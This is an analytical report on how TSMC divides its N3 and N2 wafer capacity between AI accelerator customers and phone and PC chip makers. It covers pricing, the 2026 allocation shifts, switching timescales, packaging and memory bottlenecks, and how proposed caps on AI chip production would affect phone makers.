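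A 15% price rise, to $23,000 per wafer, would also reduce the number of N3 wafers implied by revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from 670,000 to about 583,000. That would close roughly half of the gap between the implied number and N3's reported capacity.

TSMC's prices are low enough that every customer wants more wafers, so it has to choose how many each one gets. It has a financial reason to favour AI even at the same price per wafer, because accelerators also need CoWoS packaging, which TSMC sells too. The four AI chip designers that Epoch AI tracks spent $1.19 on CoWoS for every dollar they spent on wafers in 2025. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple spent $14.6 billion on wafers for its main phone and computer processors that year and about $3.5 billion on TSMC's simpler InFO packaging, or 24 cents per dollar of wafers.

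TSMC also has reasons to look after customers who bring in less money now. Apple's orders are predictable, and TSMC has known them about three years in advance. Culpium points out that Apple buys chips from at least a dozen TSMC fabs, while Nvidia's purchases are mostly at or near the leading edge. If AI demand fell, TSMC would need Apple and the other phone companies to fill its newest fabs. When TSMC rations partly by relationship, a customer's past orders, reliable forecasts and likely future business can count in its favour, even if someone else would pay more for the same wafer.

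The relationship also gives TSMC power. According to Telepolis' *TSMC zaczyna stawiać warunki. 3 nm tylko dla lojalnych klientów*, a Polish article from March 2026, a company that moves orders to another foundry risks weakening its position at TSMC. In October, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cited supply-chain sources who thought TSMC was becoming more open about its bargaining power. 张 reported that Wei said on that month's call that he did not intend to leave business to others. Some customers still look elsewhere. Tesla plans to have both Samsung and TSMC make its AI5 and AI6 chips, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, is planning his own chip factory, Terafab. Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, provided that TSMC ran the factory.

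In April Wei said that TSMC does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". But Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a kingmaker and write that AI customers had clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026.

AI's rising share of N3 doesn't settle whether TSMC favours AI customers. Nvidia and Amazon would have chosen N3 for their 2026 accelerators years earlier, so TSMC could plan for them, while phone makers expected little growth and had less reason to ask for more wafers. Favouritism would be easier to see in how TSMC divides wafers that become available unexpectedly, for example when it gets more out of an existing line or a customer cuts its order. TSMC publishes nothing about those decisions. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with its customers to allocate wafers and balance the numbers of CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators, so it does weigh some products against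 others, at least in data centres.

### How Apple paid for new nodes, and how Nvidia overtook it

Kundojjala and colleagues describe how Apple became TSMC's most important customer by promising to fill fabs that did not yet exist. Samsung made the first iPhone processor Apple designed, the A4 of 2010, but it also sold rival phones, so Apple looked for another manufacturer. Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, turned Apple down because he did not think the volume would make up for the low margin. Jeff Williams, a senior Apple executive, then asked TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, to build capacity for a 20 nm process, although TSMC was already shifting its focus to 16 nm. Apple suggested that TSMC cut its dividend to pay for the fabs, but TSMC borrowed instead and committed about $10 billion. TSMC's first iPhone processor, the A8, came out in 2014.

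In 2015, Samsung won more than 60% of Apple's orders for the next generation, which shocked TSMC's managers and led them to speed up their 10 nm process. TSMC has made all of Apple's iPhone processors since 2016.

From 20 nm onwards, Apple bought more than half of the early output of each new node, and nearly all of it in some cases. A fab needs volume to improve its yield, so Apple's orders paid for TSMC's learning on each node. Small chips also suit an immature process better than large ones. If each square millimetre had a 0.5% chance of containing a defect, about 61% of 100 mm² phone processors would work, but fewer than 2% of 800 mm² accelerator dies would, not counting any that spare circuits could rescue. This helps explain why accelerators have mostly used a process one generation behind the newest phones.

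New nodes are still costly at first. TSMC's gross margin fell slightly in the third quarter of 2026 because it was shipping more N2 wafers, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). A large customer that commits early makes the initial losses easier to bear, and Apple was that customer for about a decade. Its spending at TSMC grew from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025. Its share of TSMC's revenue rose from 9% to a peak of 25%, then fell to about 20%.

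Apple stopped being the main source of TSMC's growth around 2020. In 2018, Culpium notes, TSMC's sales would have fallen without Apple's additional purchases. In 2025, TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 11% and its high-performance computing (HPC) revenue rose 48%. HPC was already the larger category, so it added more than six times as much revenue as smartphones did. This is an imperfect comparison of Apple with AI customers, because HPC includes Apple's Mac processors as well as AI chips. But Culpium also estimated that Nvidia's own sales would grow 62% in the financial year ending in January 2026, compared with 3.6% for Apple's products in 2025.

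Nvidia may already have become TSMC's largest customer by then. Based on its own analysis and unnamed supply-chain sources, Culpium thinks Nvidia probably took first place in one or two quarters of 2025. Kundojjala and colleagues, writing in the same month, still had Apple as the largest customer by revenue. Both could be right if Apple led over the full year. Huang told Culpium that TSMC doesn't discuss the ranking. TSMC's annual report gives revenue from its largest customers without naming them.

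The change affected Apple's negotiating position. Culpium's sources say Apple now has to compete for capacity it could once take for granted, but Kundojjala and colleagues don't expect this to be permanent. TSMC designed A16, the process after N2, mainly for data-centre chips, and phone makers will skip it. A16 delivers power to the transistors from the back of the wafer, which helps large, power-hungry chips. The next process, A14, is due in 2028 and suits both phones and data centres. In Kundojjala and colleagues' model, Apple's share recovers to 67% on A14.

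### What each customer buys

Published estimates measure different things, and most cover a group of companies rather than one. In SemiAnalysis's model, phone chips use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. That is about 24% of N3 output if the total is about 1.8 million wafers, as assumed earlier. Since AI takes just under 60%, roughly 16% is left, mostly for CPUs in PCs and ordinary servers.

| Customer | Main products and nodes | Estimated share | Basis |
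|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell GPUs on the N5 family; Rubin GPUs, Vera CPUs and network switches on N3 | 7.4% of the world's N5 and N3 wafers in 2025, accelerators only | Epoch AI |
| Apple | A17 to A19 phone processors and M3 to M5 Mac processors on N3; newest chips moving to N2 | About 20% of TSMC's revenue in 2025; 48% of N2 and A16 wafers | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| Google, AMD and Amazon, accelerators | TPU v7 and v8, MI350 and Trainium3 on N3; MI400 on N2 and N3 | About 2.6% of N5 and N3 wafers in 2025, together | Derived from Epoch AI |
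| Qualcomm and MediaTek | Snapdragon 8 Elite and Dimensity phone processors on N3; some flagships on N2 | Part of the 24% of N3 that all phones use in 2026 | Derived from Chiam and colleagues |
| AMD and Intel, CPUs | AMD's PC and server processors on several nodes; Intel's Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake on N3 | Part of the remaining 16% or so of N3 in 2026 | Derived from Chiam and colleagues |

Nvidia needs N3 wafers for the GPUs, CPUs and switches in its Rubin systems, and it can't ship complete systems without enough wafers for all three. Kundojjala and colleagues expected Nvidia to use more N3 wafers than Apple by the last quarter of 2027. It could happen sooner if AI takes 86% of N3 in 2027, as Chiam and colleagues forecast two months later. That would leave at most 14% for Apple and everyone else outside AI, and Nvidia would pass 14% with a sixth of AI's wafers.

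Samsung, rather than TSMC, makes Nvidia's LPU, an AI chip that came with a business Nvidia acquired. Wei said in April, however, that TSMC was working with the customer on the next generation.

Apple's share of N3 has fallen a long way since the node's early years, when it filled more than 70% of capacity, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. They value the wafers for Apple's A-series processors at $9.7 billion in 2025 and those for its M-series at $4.9 billion. N3 brought TSMC about $25.5 billion that year, so these processors accounted for at most about 57% of N3 revenue. The true figure was lower because Apple still sold older chips that use the N5 family. Apple's share fell further in 2026 as N3 output grew and Apple began to move to N2. Macs now make up more of Apple's wafer use, and the iPhone's part has fallen from 74% to 57%.

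Two estimates agree that Apple is N2's largest early customer, with about half of the wafers. A SemiAnalysis article by Kundojjala and colleagues puts Apple's share at 48%, while a 2025 trade press report put it at more than half. The difference may arise because the 48% covers N2 and A16 together, and phone processors will not use A16. If A16 made up just 5% of the combined wafers and Apple bought none of it, Apple's share of N2 alone would be 50.5%. The estimates may also cover different periods, and Apple's share of the first wafers is likely to be higher than its share of the node's output over several years. The 48% figure deserves some caution anyway, because the same article gives two values for TSMC's CoWoS revenue in 2025, $8.4 billion and $9.6 billion.

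Apple and Nvidia have mostly used different packaging lines, so they have competed for wafers but not for packaging. That may change, because Apple plans to use some of the same stacking methods for its largest Mac processors. Apple could also move some work to Intel, whose 18A-P process might suit the basic M-series chips, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. If Apple sent Intel a fifth of those wafers, Intel would earn about $630 million, compared with the $24 billion that Apple pays TSMC.

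AMD competes for TSMC's wafers to make AI accelerators, Ryzen processors for PCs and EPYC processors for servers. The current Ryzen and EPYC generations mostly use the N5 family, and AMD has said that its next EPYC generation, code-named Venice, will use N2. So when TSMC limits AMD's wafers on a node, AMD has to decide how to split them between accelerators and CPUs. An EPYC chip may also end up in an AI data centre, and Wei admitted in April that TSMC can't tell conventional server CPUs from those that work alongside accelerators.

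Qualcomm and MediaTek supply the main processors for most high-end Android phones. They and Apple share the 437,000 N3 wafers used for phones, and no published estimate gives each company's share. MediaTek also uses N3 for some car and PC chips. Like AMD, it now has an interest in AI, because it works with Google on the TPU, so more wafers for AI could help one part of its business and harm another.

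Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, which helps turn customers' chip designs into products that TSMC can make. Amazon started putting wafers for Trainium3 into production in early 2026 and expected most of the finished chips in the second half of the year. Meta's accelerators also use N3, but in much smaller numbers.

Intel is both a customer and a rival of TSMC. If TSMC cut Intel's supply of N3 wafers, Intel, unlike AMD and Apple, could make more of its PC processors in its own fabs, as far as their capacity and yields allowed.

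### How the allocation shifted in 2026

Reports from 2026 describe TSMC allocating N3 first to a few large, long-standing customers, then giving more of it to Amazon, while phone makers moved some of their models to N2. Most of these reports come from DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper. In March, it reported that TSMC was directing much of its N3 capacity to Apple and Nvidia, with smaller amounts going to Intel and AMD. According to Maruccia's summary of the report in *TSMC's 3nm capacity is now reserved for its biggest customers only*, designers of custom AI chips such as Broadcom were having trouble increasing production. The Telepolis article relied on the same DigiTimes report, so it does not independently confirm Maruccia's account.

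DigiTimes reported in March that TSMC favored Nvidia and Apple, which buys mostly phone and Mac chips, while Broadcom, whose custom chips are for AI, was among the customers that could not get enough wafers. If the report was right, size and a long record with TSMC counted for more than the type of chip. This seems to conflict with Chiam and colleagues' claim, also from March, that AI had clear priority, although Apple's growing use of N2 may have made it easier for TSMC to supply both Apple and Nvidia.

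By September, according to Chen's unnamed supply-chain sources, Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging, but Annapurna, Amazon's chip design subsidiary, was getting more N3 capacity. The sources connected this with a rise in Amazon's tape-outs, the finished designs it sends to the fab. Amazon had used less of TSMC's leading-edge capacity than Apple or Nvidia, so its gain suggests that a newer customer can get more when it has large orders and designs ready for production. TSMC has not confirmed any of these allocations.

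Phone makers responded to the shortage by changing nodes. In July, Liu (2026) wrote in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* that they were moving their flagship processors to N2, partly for better performance but mainly to avoid N3, which had the longest queue. N2 gave only partial relief, because AI data centre chips were taking capacity there too. In March, Chiam and colleagues had predicted that companies that couldn't get enough N3 wafers would either move to N2 or keep selling existing products for longer.

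TSMC's third-quarter results are consistent with phone makers moving to N2, but they don't prove it. From the second quarter to the third, N2 revenue rose by about $2.2 billion and smartphone revenue by about $1 billion. The smartphone figure includes every node, and phone companies usually order more at that time of year, ahead of their autumn launches.

In September, Liu (2026) reported in *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* that phone chip companies had put only selected flagship processors on N2 and were keeping others on older nodes. Because N2 is also in short supply, they may have to keep splitting their product ranges between nodes through 2027.

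## How quickly wafers can move from one product to another

TSMC can switch capacity on a node from one finished design to another within months. Converting N5 capacity to N3 takes closer to a year, and opening a new fab takes several years. Moving a chip to another node or foundry also takes time because the customer must redesign it, and an accelerator needs packaging and memory that a phone processor doesn't.

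### Months: switching between finished designs

The same N3 line can make phone processors and accelerators, so switching between two finished designs mostly means loading different masks. But a half-finished Apple wafer can't become an Nvidia wafer, because each round of lithography prints part of one particular chip. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in a March 2026 podcast interview that an N3 wafer goes through about 70 rounds, 20 of them with EUV. TSMC starts about 170,000 N3 wafers a month, and each spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab, so roughly 550,000 to 790,000 are in progress at any time. If TSMC changed its allocation today, the mix of finished chips would begin to change four to six months later.

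Contracts limit switching more than machinery does. According to Patel, Nvidia secured its N3 capacity early with orders it can't cancel, and it may have paid deposits too. TSMC can't easily give those wafers to anyone else. Patel says Apple usually orders about 10% more than it needs and cuts back during the year, which leaves TSMC with wafers to reassign. He also says, based on his own reading of supply-chain data, that when Google asked for more wafers late in 2025, TSMC offered perhaps 5–10% more for 2026 and larger increases only from 2027. If he is right about both companies, TSMC can move roughly a tenth of a customer's wafers at short notice.

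A switch also requires another chip design that is ready for the same node. Patel says that designing a chip takes more than a year, and that apart from Apple only AMD has much on N2 in 2026. For now, phone makers are therefore less likely to lose N2 wafers to AI companies than N3 wafers.

### About a year: converting and sharing tools

TSMC can make more N3 wafers by converting N5 lines, because N3 uses most of the same tools. At Fab 18 in Tainan, it can convert capacity on the same site, since the fab has four N5 phases (separately equipped sections) and four N3 phases, according to Tom's Hardware.

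TSMC doesn't publish how much capacity it has converted or how long a conversion takes, but the growth of N3 in 2026 gives some idea. *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) cited a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in June, and later reports expected 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter. TSMC's next N3 fab doesn't open until 2027, so this growth must have come from existing buildings. *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (Evertiq, 2026) reported in October that TSMC was still moving N5 capacity to N3.

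Each N5 line converted to N3 leaves fewer N5 wafers for customers such as Nvidia and AMD. TSMC is replacing some of this capacity in Arizona, where it is increasing output of N4, an N5 variant, by 1.8 times in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. At its spring technology symposium, TSMC showed combined N3 and N5 capacity growing by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. Wei said on TSMC's July call that the figure was now higher, but he didn't give the new one. Conversion raises N3's share of the combined capacity but adds few wafers overall.

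Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC can share work between fabs by moving some N3 layers elsewhere instead of converting a line. The upper layers of wiring on an N3 chip are coarser than the transistors below them, so older lines can probably make some of those layers. TSMC's fabs also use standard recipes and tool settings, which should reduce the retesting that customers require when their chips move between fabs, according to Tom's Hardware.

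### Several years: new fabs

TSMC plans four new N3 fabs, and their combined effect will be small before 2028.

| Fab | Start of volume production | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first new N3 fab | First half of 2027 | On schedule in October 2026 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 | Building finished; TSMC is installing tools |
| Tainan, further N3 fab | First half of 2028 | Announced in October 2026 |
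| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 | 15,000 wafers a month planned |

The dates come from 张's transcript of the October earnings call. The Japanese capacity figure comes from a Taiwanese government filing, reported in Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026), and equals about a twelfth of N3's reported capacity in late 2026. TSMC originally planned older processes for that fab, and Tom's Hardware described its construction as stalled in June, but TSMC said in October that the N3 plan was on track.

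These dates mark the start of production, and Wei has said that a fab needs another one or two years to reach full output. The Tainan fab that opens in early 2027 may not reach it until 2028 or 2029. Strong demand hasn't shortened the process much. American customers pressed TSMC to hurry in Arizona, and in January 2026 it moved the start of production at its second fab there from 2028 to the second half of 2027, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. By October it had moved the date slightly earlier again.

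TSMC can't speed things up just by buying more machines, because it has no room for them. Chipmaking tools need a cleanroom, a large hall with filtered air and very little vibration. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC must build more cleanroom space before it can install more N3 equipment, and they expected the shortage to prevent it from meeting demand for the next two years. In April, Wei said TSMC was speeding up both cleanroom construction and tool purchases.

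The next limit may be the supply of EUV machines. Patel says ASML can make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030, and he expects them to become the main constraint on AI chips by 2028 or 2029. But TSMC said in July that it works with tool suppliers well in advance and foresaw no bottleneck for its own plans.

TSMC's planned expansion extends beyond N3. EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) reported that work on a fifth Arizona phase was due to begin on 4 December. If Wei's usual timelines apply, that phase would start production between late 2028 and late 2029 and reach full output one or two years later.

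### Moving a design to another node or foundry

A customer that can't get enough N3 wafers could redesign its chip for another process. It would then make small test chips to check whether the circuits behave as the foundry's models predict. It would also have to qualify the final product before selling it, by checking that chips from the new line are fast enough, reliable and likely to last.

Patel's figure of more than a year covers the design of a chip. Wei said in July that moving to a new foundry takes about five years, including learning the technology, running test chips, preparing capacity and increasing production. He has an interest in making a move look hard. A company that wants a second supplier for a small chip, on a process that the other foundry already runs, could probably do it faster.

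Samsung is the most obvious alternative. Sohail puts the yield of its 2 nm process at about 60% and describes it as a possible backup for small orders. That figure is hard to interpret without the size of the chip. If it refers to a 100 mm² phone processor, Samsung's defect rate is about the same as in the earlier example of an immature process, in which very few large accelerator dies come out perfect. In that case, Samsung could take over production of phone processors much more easily than that of large accelerators.

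Intel offers less wafer capacity to outside customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Intel earned at most about $3.6 billion from its EUV processes in 2025, mostly from its own products. That is less than a seventeenth of what TSMC earned from N5 and N3. Intel's packaging business is more useful to AI companies than its wafers.

AI companies could also return to N7, where they wouldn't compete with new phones, but Patel doubts that many will. Large models run on hundreds of chips, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. Each chip made on an older process does less work, so a model has to be split among more chips and spends more time moving data between them.

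### What accelerators could gain from phone wafers

Chiam and colleagues worked out what would happen if TSMC gave some of the 437,000 N3 wafers that phone chips use in 2026 to AI accelerators instead. The last two rows below are calculated from their numbers and the earlier figure of 580 working phone processors per wafer.

| | 5% of phone wafers | 25% of phone wafers |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers moved | 21,850 | 109,250 |
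| Extra Rubin GPUs | about 0.1 million | about 0.7 million |
| Or extra TPU v7s | about 0.3 million | about 1.5 million |
| Rubin GPUs per wafer | 2 to 7, because of rounding | about 6.4 |
| Phone processors given up | about 13 million | about 63 million |

The result of about six GPUs per wafer is surprisingly low, because a wafer has room for the dies of about 32 Rubin GPUs, and about 22 remain after the yield losses assumed earlier.

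The most likely explanation is that SemiAnalysis counts the N3 wafers for the whole Rubin system, including its CPUs and networking chips. Patel says a gigawatt of data-centre capacity built with Rubin needs about 55,000 N3 wafers. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, a gigawatt would contain about 350,000 GPUs, or 2.8 kW for each GPU and its share of everything else in the data centre. That is believable if the GPU draws around 2 kW. SemiAnalysis therefore seems to have counted wafers the same way for both figures.

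However, if a wafer yields 22 GPUs, the other chips would have to take up about 2.4 times as much wafer area as the GPUs. Even if only half of the GPU dies work, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the other chips would still need about 1.5 times as much. Part of the gap remains unexplained. Rubin's yield may be below half, or SemiAnalysis may include losses it hasn't itemised.

Whatever the cause, it changes how many phone processors an AI GPU displaces. One Rubin GPU displaces about 20 based on die area alone, or about 90 based on SemiAnalysis's figures.

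Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to give up some wafers voluntarily. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had placed orders on the assumption that phone sales would grow by a low single-digit percentage in 2026, but rising memory prices made a low double-digit fall more likely. If sales fell by 12% instead of rising by 3%, phone makers would need about 15% fewer processors, between the 5% and 25% cases. The reduction on N3 would probably be smaller, since N3 chips go into expensive phones, which Wei said in April were selling better than the rest. Even if phone makers gave up all 437,000 wafers, AI companies would gain about 2.8 million Rubin GPUs, or roughly eight gigawatts using Patel's figure.

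### What phone makers could do with AI wafers

Wafers can also move from AI to phones. The 55,000 N3 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin would make about 32 million phone processors. SemiAnalysis puts AI's use of N3 in 2026 at about a million wafers, which would make about 580 million phone processors. Phone makers' own 437,000 wafers make about 250 million.

Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel already have phone or PC processors in production on N3, so TSMC could start more wafers for these processors almost at once. The finished chips would arrive four to six months later.

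Demand is the larger obstacle. In July an analyst suggested that TSMC's customers at N3 and below wanted 30–50% more wafers than they were getting. If the same is true of phone makers at N3, they would take another 130,000 to 220,000 wafers, less than a quarter of AI's million. PC and server processors would use some of the rest. To use all of it, phone makers would have to put N3 chips in cheaper models, where a $34 wafer cost per processor is harder to recover. Those models would also need new designs, which would take more than a year.

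TSMC does not expect strong consumer demand either. Wei said in October that rising component prices were still hurting consumer and price-sensitive markets, and that TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027. Freed N3 wafers would relieve a shortage of high-end processors within half a year, but many of the wafers would probably go unused at first.

### Why packaging and memory limit accelerators

An extra N3 wafer can be used for AI accelerators only if the chip designer can also get CoWoS packaging and HBM. A Rubin GPU uses eight HBM stacks of 12 memory chips each, according to a news report quoted in Parekh's newsletter post *AI*. The 0.7 million extra GPUs in the 25% case would therefore need 5.6 million HBM stacks, containing about 67 million memory chips.

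The component that limits AI chip production has changed several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies the main bottleneck as packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM for the rest of 2025. It describes wafers as a softer constraint in those years because AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for them. AI companies had no comparable group of buyers to outbid for HBM, and few for packaging.

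By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought N3 wafers had become the main bottleneck and CoWoS was easing. But in April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that the CoWoS shortage had persisted and spread to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials. In July, Wei said packaging was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. Chiam and colleagues also say TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have. If so, TSMC could have enough packaging for the AI wafers it planned but lack the capacity for extra wafers moved from phones to AI chips at short notice.

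The extra packaging would be fairly modest. If each HBM stack covers about 110 mm², a Rubin package needs an interposer of at least 2,500 mm², and a CoWoS wafer holds at most about 15 such interposers. Packaging 0.7 million GPUs would then take at least 47,000 CoWoS wafers, about three weeks of TSMC's output at the end of 2025. TSMC is also expanding packaging faster than wafer production. Tom's Hardware reports planned CoWoS growth of 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, and TSMC is converting a former display factory in Tainan that should produce more than 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026.

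AI companies can also use other packagers. Nvidia has used Amkor, an American packaging company, for some H200 GPUs, and Amazon and Google are adopting Intel's EMIB packaging to different degrees. Wei said he welcomed Intel's technology because it would let customers use more of TSMC's wafers.

HBM is harder to expand. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin needs about 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the memory chips used to make HBM. That is about three DRAM wafers for every N3 wafer, so the 25% case would require roughly 340,000 DRAM wafers. Epoch AI says the three HBM makers have effectively sold out and expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and EUV machines.

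Memory makers could convert some ordinary DRAM production to HBM, but they have little reason to do so at current prices. Profit margins on ordinary DRAM had caught up with those on HBM contracts, and Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit. That ratio rises to nearly four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free memory equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026. Because HBM needs three to four times the capacity per bit, the freed production lines could supply only about 20–27% of that demand.

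Extra accelerator dies stay in storage until packaging and memory are available. At the end of the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI counted Blackwell chips in Nvidia's inventory that had used N5-family wafers but not yet CoWoS capacity or HBM. If a phone maker's wafer were used for accelerators instead, the dies could also wait for months while the phone maker had fewer processors.

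## What different production caps would do to the shared wafers

A production cap could give phone and PC makers more wafers than they get now or take most of their wafers away. It depends on what counts toward the cap and which customers TSMC serves first with the remaining capacity. No government has adopted such a cap.

### What a cap could count

An accelerator cap could limit either the number of AI accelerators that companies make or the accelerators' total computing power. If a rule halved the number of accelerators, Nvidia could put four dies in each GPU instead of two and use as many wafers as before. A limit on computing power would avoid this problem, and it would free more wafers over time because each new node fits the same computing power into less silicon.

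An AI wafer cap limits the wafers used for AI chips. It could include host CPUs and network switches, which an accelerator cap leaves out. But someone would have to decide which chips count as AI, and TSMC doesn't always know whether a server CPU will be used for AI. The cap would encourage designers to get as much computing power as possible from each wafer, which might lead some to move to N2 sooner. AI companies would then compete harder with phone makers for N2 while using less of N3.

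A total wafer cap limits all leading-edge wafer starts, whatever chips they carry. It is the easiest cap to check, because inspectors only have to count the wafers that enter the fab, but phone and PC processors also count toward the limit.

Governments could also limit CoWoS packaging or HBM. Accelerators use nearly all of both, so a limit on either would affect little else. Its effect on wafers would be much like that of an accelerator cap, since Nvidia has no use for dies that can't be packaged.

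A limit on HBM would also help phone buyers by freeing capacity to make ordinary memory. On Chiam and colleagues' figures, consumer devices use roughly three times as many bits of memory as HBM supplies. Each bit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory, so the two need similar amounts of capacity. Halving HBM output would therefore free enough capacity to make about 50% more ordinary memory for consumer devices, though some of that capacity would go to servers instead.

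Designers could partly get around a limit on packaging or memory. Intel's EMIB and other methods could replace CoWoS unless the rule covered them too. Some accelerators could also do without HBM, but those using ordinary memory would compete with phones for it, and those keeping more data in on-die memory would need more wafer area.

### What people have proposed

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition against developing AI far more capable than people. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks such AI could cause human extinction. The treaty relies mainly on monitoring. A technical body would track each new AI chip from the fabrication of its memory and logic dies until a company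 installed it in a declared data centre. Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could monitor it.

The draft also allows a council, at first only the United States and China, to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would let members replace ageing chips and expand modestly. It is meant to stop a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and then racing ahead. The draft gives no number, but the limit could be tight. Suppose the number of AI chips in use doubled over the past year, so that half of them are new. If chips last four years, a quarter of the stock needs replacing each year, which equals half of the past year's output. A limit that allowed only replacement would then halve production.

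Scher and colleagues prefer to let production continue because people could use the chips to run existing AI systems, but they would consider banning all new AI chips if monitoring and controls on smuggling proved impossible. Under a ban, inspectors would still have to check that the fabs were making only other products.

The proposal closest to an accelerator cap is in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a white paper whose authors include a member of the campaign group PauseAI. Governments would set production quotas for high-performance AI chips and divide them among manufacturers, who would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. Foundries would record each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would compare the ledger with the factory's output. The same ledger could support a cap on AI wafers.

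Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest defining the restricted chips by computing density, memory bandwidth or benchmark results. A rule based only on density might include phone processors made on N3, which may do nearly as much work per square millimetre as some accelerators. Memory bandwidth would separate phone processors from accelerators more reliably, because phones don't use HBM.

The white paper compares its quotas to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's limits on controlled medicines, OPEC's oil production targets and a 1933 American law that paid farmers to grow less. Governments could similarly pay TSMC for production lines that a cap left idle, which would reduce its losses and perhaps keep the lines available for other chips.

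*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds production caps in only these two. Koopmanschap also worked on the white paper. He and Barten argue that governments could halt AI chip production if necessary, because so few fabs, packaging plants and HBM makers exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), one of the other six, discusses tracking chips from the fab onwards without limiting production.

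US policy has focused on who buys the chips. Draft rules from March 2026 would require security assurances or investment in US data centres for large exports, according to The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. The rules wouldn't limit production, but they could reduce it by discouraging some buyers.

An international cap also has little political support for now. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that in September 2026 President Trump rejected a proposal to slow development of the most advanced AI models. The executive behind the proposal conceded that the United States and China might not be able to agree on a limit they could verify.

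### Whether the spillovers would stay small

Scher and colleagues write that monitoring AI chip production would have "relatively small spillover effects". They acknowledge that phone chips are made with the same processes, but say inspectors could easily recognise current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. This is convincing for monitoring, because each product has its own masks, so TSMC knows which product is on each wafer, and phone processors could leave the fab with few extra checks.

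The claim doesn't apply to a cap, because a cap changes how many wafers each customer gets. An accelerator cap could affect phone makers greatly, and at first probably for the better, by freeing wafers they want. Under a total wafer cap, telling the chips apart would protect phone makers only if the rules also gave them priority. Phones and accelerators now share more capacity than when Scher and colleagues wrote. They noted that most AI chips used versions of N5, but the newest accelerators moved to N3 in 2026. Their test would also miss the CPUs and switches in AI data centres, which don't carry HBM.

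The draft's rule on equipment sales would affect phones more than its monitoring would. Sales of equipment for making AI chips would need the agreement of both the United States and China, even between member countries. The draft's definition of this equipment includes lithography and etching machines, which TSMC also uses to make phone chips. China could therefore block a shipment of EUV machines from the Netherlands to a TSMC fab in Arizona. If either country used this power often, TSMC's leading-edge capacity would stop growing, and the rule would work like a cap on total wafers, which neither proposal includes.

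The draft also controls ordinary chips made on 28 nm or newer processes, including the main processors of nearly all new phones and PCs. Companies could sell them freely among member countries but would need authorisation to sell them elsewhere. Buyers in non-member countries could lose access to new phone processors even if TSMC had plenty of wafers.

### A node with 100 wafers

Suppose a node makes 100 wafers a month, 60 for AI chips and 40 for everything else. This split is close to the SemiAnalysis estimate for N3 in 2026. The other 40 include wafers for server and networking chips as well as phone and PC processors.

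If a cap on AI wafers halves AI's 60 wafers, it frees 30. Other customers could then have up to 70 wafers instead of 40, an increase of 75%.

A cap on accelerators alone might free fewer wafers than one that also covered the CPUs and switches that support them. Comparing the SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimates for 2026 suggests that of every 60 wafers used for these chips, roughly 36 go to accelerators and 24 to the supporting chips. Halving accelerator production would free 18 of the 60, or 30 if AI companies also halved their orders for supporting chips. They would need fewer switches, but AI agents have raised demand for CPUs, so CPU orders might fall less.

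Suppose a cap on total wafers cuts the node's output from 100 wafers to 80. If TSMC gives AI customers priority, they keep their 60 and everyone else gets 20, half as many as before. If TSMC cuts all customers by the same proportion, AI customers get 48 and the others get 32. If a rule protects the other customers, they keep all 40 of theirs and AI customers get 40.

The table repeats the calculation for a node on which AI takes 86 wafers, the SemiAnalysis forecast for N3 in 2027.

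| Cap and priority rule | AI starts at 60: AI / other chips | AI starts at 86: AI / other chips |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60 / 40 | 86 / 14 |
| AI's wafers halved | 30 / up to 70 | 43 / up to 57 |
| Total of 80, AI first | 60 / 20 | 80 / 0 |
| Total of 80, equal percentage cuts | 48 / 32 | 69 / 11 |
| Total of 80, other chips protected | 40 / 40 | 66 / 14 |

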